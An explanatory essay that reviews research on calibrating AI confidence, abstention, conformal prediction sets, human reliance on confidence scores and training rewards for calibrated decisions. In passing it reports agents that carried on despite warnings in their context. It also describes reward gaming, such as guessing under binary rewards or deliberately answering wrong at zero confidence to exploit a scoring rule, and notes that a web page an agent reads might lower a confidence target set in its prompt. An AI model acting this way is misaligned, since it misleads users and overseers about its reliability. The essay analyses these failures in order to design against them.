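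Changing what the source passed on gives better evidence. The table shows how many questions the system answered correctly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, as its language model.

| What the receiver used | Reading (1,000 questions) | General reasoning (480) | Maths (314) | Combining documents (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further: the source's own answer | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
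| Probabilities, with LProp's network | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Probabilities, with a standard network of similar size | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| A written summary of the source's evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and activations (full LProp) | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Full LProp did best on every task, beating the better of the two networks that used only probabilities by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points. This is evidence that a component needs to pass on more than a few good scores. But a written summary of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which a person could also read, came within 2 points of full LProp on every task.

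It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from passing on uncertainty. The written summary described evidence that was available only to the source, and the activations may contain some of it too. A receiver given more facts should do better even without information about the source's uncertainty. No receiver was given an answer without probabilities, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from dropping uncertainty altogether.

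Shi and colleagues also compared LProp with four other methods for tracking an agent's uncertainty, using two small models on the same four tasks. LProp was best at separating right answers from wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and task. On the reading task with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the next best method. It also processed only 578 tokens per question, while the others processed between 1,633 and 4,733. Some of LProp's lead may come from training, since its network had learned from 4,096 similar reading questions and the other methods got training only where they required it.

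LProp needs access to a model's activations, and its network works only with the model it was trained for, so it can't pass uncertainty information to another company's model that accepts only text. A model that receives the information may still not act on it. Liu and colleagues' agents carried on even though the warning was already in their context.

### Whether people use a confidence score

The last component is often a person. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI. Showing people the AI's confidence led them to follow the AI more often when it was more confident, as they should, but did not make their final answers more accurate.

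This can happen even if people use the score sensibly. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is low, and a person who ignores it there is right on 55%. The person trusts the AI less on the right questions and still does slightly worse than if they had followed it. The score improves decisions only if the person knows something the AI doesn't, or can find it out. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also suggest that what is missing may be human knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. A person who finds the same questions hard is like the checker that makes the same mistakes as the model.

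The result seems fairly general. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no statistically significant difference.

The wording of a hedge can affect how much users rely on an AI's answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and others had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. This seemed to be because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically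 significant.

A model's explanation of an answer can also leave out its uncertainty about that answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and others asked people to read models' explanations and estimate how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

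An AI's displayed confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Jingshu Li and others found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. This is a problem if people are expected to overrule an AI when they are surer than it is, because their confidence is no longer independent of the AI's. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect.

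### Giving people a set of answers

A system can also show a person several possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a popular way of doing this, called conformal prediction. In its example, a doctor who sees patients online uses a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Conformal prediction might give the doctor a set of three possibilities: pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), Lyme disease, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The method is designed so that such sets contain the right diagnosis at least, say, 90% of the time.

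To build the sets, the designers score how badly each diagnosis fits a photo, using a measure such as one minus the model's probability for it. They calculate this misfit score for the true diagnosis in 99 past cases and use the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new photo, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new patient is like the earlier ones, the true diagnosis's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 cases, so the set has at least a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

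Like calibration, this guarantee holds only on average. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 patients with common conditions, but for only 54% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall rate is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes wrongly describe the 90% as applying to the individual patient. No method can guarantee that rate for every patient without assumptions about how the data arise.

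The set also leaves out how likely each member is. If the doctor would refer a patient for any cancer risk above 10%, it matters whether the probability of lymphoma is 30% or 6%, but the set may look the same in both cases. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could work out the best action directly. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a set isn't properly defined. A set suits someone who wants the best result in the worst case, but a doctor who always reasoned like that would treat cancer as likely whenever the set included one.

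Still, a busy doctor might not have thought of Lyme disease but might know that this patient has just been hiking in an area full of ticks. A set of possible conditions lets the doctor use that knowledge, and designers can produce one when they don't have enough data to calibrate a probability for every condition.

Experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what people may do with the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez found that 2,751 study participants did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer. They had the same information in both conditions, so the improvement came from restricting their choices. But even a doctor who knows the right answer can't give it if it isn't in the set.

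Most of these experiments count correct answers, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor may be right to investigate melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because delaying melanoma treatment is dangerous. That decision would usually count as an error. Showing people a confidence score might therefore help them avoid the worst mistakes without raising their accuracy, and a study like Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's wouldn't detect this benefit.

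Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that some kinds of doubt can't be expressed as percentages. They describe a patient who keeps coming back with vague and changing complaints, which might be a sign of domestic abuse. A system can give probabilities for various illnesses, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse, and what to write down if asking could put the patient in danger. They propose that the system suggest spending more time on the patient's own story, and that doctors, ethicists and patient advocates decide together when it should do this and how it should word the suggestion.

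They don't test the idea. The probability of abuse surely matters to whether the doctor should ask about it, but a list of illness probabilities wouldn't prompt the doctor to ask unless somebody had included abuse.

### Warnings that people ignore

Doctors already receive many automatic warnings about combining medicines. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and others, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

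Even perfect alerts would mostly turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a chatbot warns the reader whenever its confidence in an answer about medicines is below the decision threshold of 91%. If the answers with warnings have an average confidence of 80%, four out of five of them are right. A reader who ignores the warnings will usually come to no harm and may well conclude that they are useless, even though acting on those answers does more harm than good on average.

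The problem gets worse when errors are more serious, because the threshold is higher. If every answer below 99% confidence gets a warning, the warning on an answer at 95% confidence will be a false alarm 19 times out of 20. People therefore get the least encouragement to take warnings seriously when ignoring them would do the most harm.

Fewer warnings can lead to inattention too. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. The car's fleet had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone.

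There is good evidence from weather forecasting that people can learn to use uncertainty if designers present it well. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide whether to salt roads before a cold night. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. But these people knew what salting and ice would cost them, and they made the same kind of decision repeatedly. Someone asking a chatbot about two medicines may do it only once, with little idea of how bad a mistake would be, and may never find out whether the answer was right.

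Designers can also make a warning show how harmful an error could be. Marilyn Paterno and others compared two hospitals in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009). One hospital showed all its alerts the same way, and the other sorted them by how dangerous the drug combination was. Doctors accepted 10% of moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 29% at the second, so sorting may have nearly tripled acceptance, though doctors still overrode most of these alerts. For the most serious alerts, the figures were 34% and 100%, but the second hospital's software wouldn't let a doctor order both drugs in those cases, so the 100% doesn't really show that presentation helped.

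## Ways to make a system act on its uncertainty

Designers can make an AI system act on its uncertainty in four main ways, so that less depends on people heeding its warnings.

| Design | What changes | What it needs | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| External rule | What happens to the model's output | A confidence score and some labelled examples | Fewer errors on familiar questions, often at the price of many unanswered ones |
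| Training with error costs | The model's stated confidence, or when it abstains | Questions with known answers | Much better calibration, and models that follow a stated target |
| Training from belief to action | How the model turns a probability and costs into a choice | The model's own probabilities and stated costs | Fewer choices that contradict the model's stated belief |
| Probabilistic or loss-fitted architecture | How the model represents what is likely, or where it is most accurate | More computation, or a known loss | Better decisions when the model can't be accurate everywhere |

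### Adding a rule outside the model

An external rule doesn't change the model, but in RiskEval it improved all ten models' scores on the hardest questions. A rule can also make a system ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Allen Ren and others, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one on it. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, the method that gave the doctor a set of diagnoses, to decide which steps are plausible enough to keep. If only one step is left, the robot takes it, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

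KnowNo works with existing language models and guarantees a minimum success rate. If the sets include the right step at least 85% of the time and people choose correctly when asked, the robot will do the right thing at least 85% of the time, as long as its tasks resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. But the guarantee treats all failures as equally serious. A robot that sometimes microwaves the metal bowl can meet the same target as one that sometimes fetches the wrong mug, so the designers still need a stricter target for dangerous steps.

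A robot can also ask too many questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac, gives the robot's language model worked examples from similar tasks. These help it identify which instructions are ambiguous, so the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate numerically, at each step, their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. Matsnev prompted them to ask for clarification whenever this uncertainty reached 0.5, and tested five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks after removing details from half the instructions. For example, an agent might have to "put a mug somewhere" without knowing where the user wanted it.

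On the household tasks, these agents correctly decided whether to ask 68% of the time on average, compared with 58% for agents that reported only their confidence in the action. On the shopping tasks, accuracy rose from 32% to 49%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The paper emphasises F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of unclear tasks it asked about. F1 rose by 73% on the household tasks, from 0.39 to 0.68, but an agent that always asked would have scored about 0.67.

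The best cut-off also varied between models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 became much better at deciding when to ask, while GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking.

Sometimes no cut-off is good enough. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* looked for cut-offs that would give 95% assurance that at most 20% of the answers given were wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had one, and none did when the limit was 10%. This is partly because each search used only 200 labelled questions. To be 95% sure that a system's error rate is below 10%, you can accept at most 12 errors in 200 answers, and fewer if you have tried several cut-offs. A system may therefore have to withhold good answers because it was tested on too few questions.

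### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An external rule depends on the score it receives, and ordinary training can make that score worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess.

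Adam Kalai and others argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks encourage guessing in the same way. They propose stating a confidence target in the test instructions. With a target of 90%, a correct answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 9 points, and "I don't know" earn 0. For a target of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the threshold formula solved for λ. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, application and users.

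In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and others make a model's reward depend on the confidence it reports. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and its reward is 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, the reward is 0.96 for a correct answer and −0.64 for a wrong one.

This reward has no term for abstention, but you can derive the reward by averaging over many decisions about whether to answer. Suppose a user has a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t, and abstaining earns 0. These are the rewards from the threshold formula multiplied by 1 − t, so the best choice is the same. The model states its confidence p, and a program gives the answer only if p is at least t. Nobody knows the user's threshold in advance, so let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely.

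The program answers when the threshold is between 0 and p, and abstains otherwise. If the answer is correct, the average reward is

∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2.

If it is wrong, the average reward is

∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2.

Doubling these gives 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)², and −p². These are exactly the rewards Damani and others use.

Now suppose the answer's real chance of being correct is q. The expected reward is

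q(p − p²/2) − (1 − q)p²/2 = qp − p²/2,

which is highest when p = q. If the real chance is 60%, for example, saying 60% earns 0.18 on average and saying 80% earns 0.16. The model does best by reporting the probability that would be most useful to a user whose threshold it doesn't know.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The averaged reward is half the outcome minus half the Brier score. For any given answer, it therefore ranks confidence reports exactly as the Brier score does, while the outcome term rewards the model for being correct. A model rewarded on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence.

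*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty for bad calibration must be bounded to keep a model from gaining by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This rules out the commonly used logarithmic score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and says so. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a logarithmic penalty, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier score as the penalty, reporting 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average, which is more than the 0 it would still get for the deliberately wrong answer.

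The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average over decisions with different thresholds. Choosing a scoring rule therefore also means choosing which users matter most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only 1% of the weight falls on thresholds above 99%. A model that says 99% when the truth is 99.9% loses just 0.00004 of the averaged reward, so training will hardly correct it. But the model is overstating the chance of an error tenfold, which matters a great deal for a car that should brake whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 0.1%.

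Damani and others report that their method substantially improved calibration on several datasets without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration. Their method also did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to score the answers.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of reward by averaging over thresholds and used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems. The table shows results on 100 very hard maths problems and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

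| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Facts: accuracy | Facts: calibration error | Facts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Trained with the averaged reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Confidence from the critic network | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

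The small model became better than GPT-5 at telling its right maths answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. Training on maths also improved its calibration on factual questions, which suggests that part of the skill carries over. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that this proves calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. But a calibration error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy is still very large, about the same as if a model said it was 52% confident in every answer.

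The critic is a second network that predicts rewards during training, and developers normally discard it afterwards. Its prediction was the best calibrated confidence score of all on maths, but it was much worse than the trained report on factual questions. The model that answers the questions never receives this score, so the system would need an external rule to use it.

### Stating the target in the prompt

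Wu and colleagues first tried to do without an external rule. They put a randomly chosen target in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, so that the model would learn to abstain more when the target was higher. But the model abstained about as often at every target, and too much even when the target was zero.

Earlier researchers thought the mixture of targets had made the training too noisy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem more specifically to how the training method adjusts rewards. The method generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The division can remove the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Suppose two of four responses abstain and the other two are wrong. With a target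 of 50%, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. With a target of 90%, they are 0, 0, −9 and −9. After the adjustment, both sets become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The difference survives only in groups that contain correct, wrong and abstaining responses, and these were rare, so He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But a target of 99% carries a penalty of 99, and without the division a few such questions could overwhelm everything else the model was learning. They therefore shrank all the rewards at high targets, slightly at first and more as training went on. This doesn't change when it is best to answer, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number.

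With these changes, a single model learned to respond to different targets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention by a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) rose from about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of its ten accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. But on a set of obscure factual questions, the average shortfall was 37 points. A user who asked for 90% accuracy on those questions would have received mostly wrong answers, and nothing in the model's behaviour would have shown that it had missed the target.

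### A trained rule against an added one

The model that follows a target has uncertainty built into its decisions, so it is a good one to compare fairly with an external rule. He and colleagues trained the same base models with Damani's method and had a program withhold any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. A correct answer scored one minus the target, a wrong answer scored minus the target, and an abstention scored zero. The table gives average scores over ten targets from 0 to 90%, with all questions pooled.

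| Model size | Result | Trained to follow the target | Stated confidence plus external rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Score | 0.214 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion | Shortfall in accuracy | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 30 billion | Score | 0.261 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | Shortfall in accuracy | 0.1 points | 2.5 points |

The external rule earned more with the small model, but the trained rule earned more with the large one. The large models had similar error rates overall when He and colleagues compared them at equal coverage. The two systems were therefore about equally good at ranking their answers, and differed mainly in how many answers they gave at each target. An engineer can change that number by recalibrating the scores, but this comparison didn't include recalibration.

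The trained rule allows finer control than recalibration can. Damani's method produced confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so no cut-off could separate two answers that both had 80% confidence. The model trained to follow targets changed its behaviour gradually as the target moved one point at a time. It could also become more selective than Damani's system when a user wanted very few errors.

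In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B. In one, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector, made from a second copy of it, to judge whether each answer was correct. A program then withheld answers when the selector's recalibrated score was too low.

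With the selector, the system answered 31% of trivia questions, compared with 20% using the original model's recalibrated confidence. The error rate among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. The improvement came from a better score, whose AUROC was 0.85 rather than 0.78. Using the same training labels only to adjust the old score brought no improvement.

The three changes that Terven and colleagues tested in reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results. Some training runs did better and others did worse. This is weak evidence against training the model itself, because each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector and 30,000 for He and colleagues' models. They also didn't plan a direct statistical test of the selector against the retrained models.

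On a second set of questions, taken from real web searches, every method scored below zero on average, so always abstaining would have been better. The selector still ranked answers on these questions better than the original score did, but its cut-offs came from the trivia questions and let through too many errors.

### Teaching the step from belief to action

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained six small models to choose the action that follows from their own probability estimates and the stated costs.

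Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five sets of costs. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, and a college must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9%. The model first estimates that chance from the student's record. In a new conversation, it sees the same record with the costs, and gives both a probability and a decision. The researchers described each decision in eight equivalent ways, including as a bet, an insurance policy and a choice between payments.

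When the untrained models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. The probabilities also shifted when the costs appeared, by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. This shift is a distortion, because a student doesn't become more likely to drop out when dropping out would cost more. An external rule that used the probability from the second conversation would therefore start from a distorted estimate, even if its formula was good.

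Yamin and colleagues trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability estimates with the actions that follow from them. The examples didn't include actual outcomes, so the training could make a model consistent without making it accurate. After training, every model contradicted itself less often, and the improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects, such as from education to finance.

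When the decision was described in a way unlike any in training, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted their own probabilities in 16–43% of decisions. Reasoning first helped much more. With it, the three strongest models had error rates below 2% on familiar descriptions after training, but their error rates with reasoning had been only 5–8% before training. On unfamiliar types of description, training made three of the six reasoning models worse. The models had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of wording better than they had learned the general rule.

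A careful system should also detect when information about the costs is missing. In half of another set of problems, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention would take. When answering without reasoning, untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of problems. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93%. But the trained models still chose wrongly in 12–27% of the problems that stated both costs.

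For five of the six models, the best solution was to split the work between two trained models. One checked whether both costs were present and passed complete problems to the other, which had been trained only to turn a belief into a decision. With those five, this routed system got 88–99% of the problems entirely right.

It might be possible to divide the work further. A model could extract the probability and the two costs from the text, and an ordinary program could apply the threshold formula without arithmetic mistakes. Yamin and colleagues don't compare their models with such a program, so it isn't clear how much a model gains by learning the formula.

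### Fitting predictions to the decision

The methods so far take a probability the model has already computed and then factor in how bad each mistake would be. If that probability is accurate, separating the two steps doesn't make the decision worse. But a model that has to simplify may leave out the possibility that matters most.

In 2011, Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the example of a nuclear power plant that might be overheating. Suppose the temperature is 98% likely to be about 500 degrees and 2% likely to be about 900, and anything above 800 is dangerous. A program that can store only a normal distribution might keep the correct mean, 508 degrees, and the correct standard deviation, 56 degrees. It would then put the chance of danger at about one in ten million instead of one in 50. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the operators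 should shut the plant down, but they could not reach that decision by applying any external rule to the simplified distribution.

Their method, loss-calibrated inference, simplifies the probabilities in a way that accounts for how harmful each mistake would be. It might describe ordinary temperatures less accurately so that it still includes the chance of a dangerous one. Adam Cobb, Stephen Roberts and Yarin Gal extended the method to neural networks in 2018.

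Decision-focused learning applies a similar idea to training. It rewards a model for predictions that lead to good decisions, rather than for accurate predictions. Suppose one route to the airport takes 30 minutes and another takes 32. A model that predicts 33 and 32 minutes is nearly right, but sends the driver the slower way. Another that predicts 20 and 22 is ten minutes out on both routes, but picks the faster one. Decision-focused learning would favor the second model. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), Bryan Wilder, Bistra Dilkina and Milind Tambe found that this training improved decisions in several applications, and that standard measures of accuracy were a poor guide to which model would lead to the best decisions.

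These are the best arguments for including the consequences of errors in the model, because an external rule can't recover information that the prediction leaves out. They apply mainly when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, as with the linear classifiers Gopalan and colleagues discuss. Sometimes there is an easier solution. If the engineers know that temperatures above 800 degrees are dangerous, they can ask the program for the probability of exceeding 800 and let the operators weigh the consequences.

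Other architectures keep more information about uncertainty but don't use the costs. *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) describes a small language model with random variation in its internal calculations. Running the model several times on the same text shows how much its predictions vary, and a controller uses that variation to decide whether to answer, compute further, look for more context or abstain. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for a similar model without the randomness.

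The evidence that the controller helped is weaker. Ruffenach measured the system's accuracy minus a small penalty for computation, and it scored 0.105 on 200 examples. In a separate validation test, the same model predicted the next word correctly 16.6% of the time. If it answered every time at that accuracy, it would score about 0.146. The two figures come from different examples, but they provide no evidence that the controller justified its computation. The controller compares an uncertainty score with three fixed cut-offs, so even here an external rule turns the uncertainty into an action.

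### The case for keeping the parts separate

The oldest objection to building error penalties into a model, from Jeffrey, is that they suit only one kind of user. For example, a model that has learned to abstain when its confidence is below 91% will refuse quiz questions it should answer. Some researchers have trained a separate model for each penalty and argued that a single model can't learn to serve every user.

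The results from He and colleagues are a good reply, since their model adapts to an accuracy target in the prompt. But a single target treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A doctor who worries much more about missing a disease than about a false alarm can't express that as one required accuracy. Yamin and colleagues' models can take separate penalties for two kinds of error, but only for a choice between two actions.

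If the target is part of the prompt, a user or a web page that an agent reads might be able to lower it. An operator can instead put a cut-off in a separate program, where neither can change it.

Separate parts are also easier to inspect. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a harmful answer. If the records show a stated confidence of 95% and a cut-off of 91%, the investigators should look at the model's calibration. If they show 80% and a cut-off of 50%, the cut-off was too low. A model that takes a target and answers directly leaves no such record. To estimate how confident their model was overall, He and colleagues had to run it at ten targets and count how often it abstained at each.

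A readable confidence score can be misleading. The models tested in RiskEval stated a confidence that they didn't act on, so an investigator who relied on it would have misunderstood why they answered. Testing what a system does at different targets is slower, but it measures the behaviour that affects people. This is a reason to test an integrated system thoroughly, though such testing doesn't make a single harmful answer easier to explain.

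Training on decisions can also make the reported probabilities less accurate. Suppose developers train a model through a program with a single cut-off of 91%, and reward it only for the final result. Answers at 92% and 99% both pass and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training keeps the two numbers accurate. The model could learn to report 99% for every answer that should pass and 10% for every other answer. That would work for the original user, but a user with a 95% cut-off couldn't tell which answers to trust. Decision-focused learning can also make a model's estimates less accurate, as when the airport model chooses the right route but gets the journey time wrong by ten minutes.

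Averaging over all thresholds prevents this, because each change in the stated confidence then affects some possible decision. Another safeguard is to ask for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the stakes. Yamin and colleagues used such probabilities as training targets, which cut the distortion from at least 16 percentage points to between 2 and 12 for models answering without reasoning.

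Matsnev argues the opposite, that keeping uncertainty outside the model can hurt performance on the task itself. The agents had to spend part of their reasoning describing their doubts, and Matsnev thinks developers should instead train models to handle uncertainty internally. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the two-number method, but with at most 2,500 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance. The loss may be real for harder tasks, since GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32% to 19%, but that comparison involved only about 100 tasks.

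A designer can also combine the two approaches. A model trained to follow a 91% target could decide for itself when to answer questions about medicines and state its confidence separately. If it answered but put its confidence at 70%, either the decision or the number would be wrong, and a program could send the question to a pharmacist.
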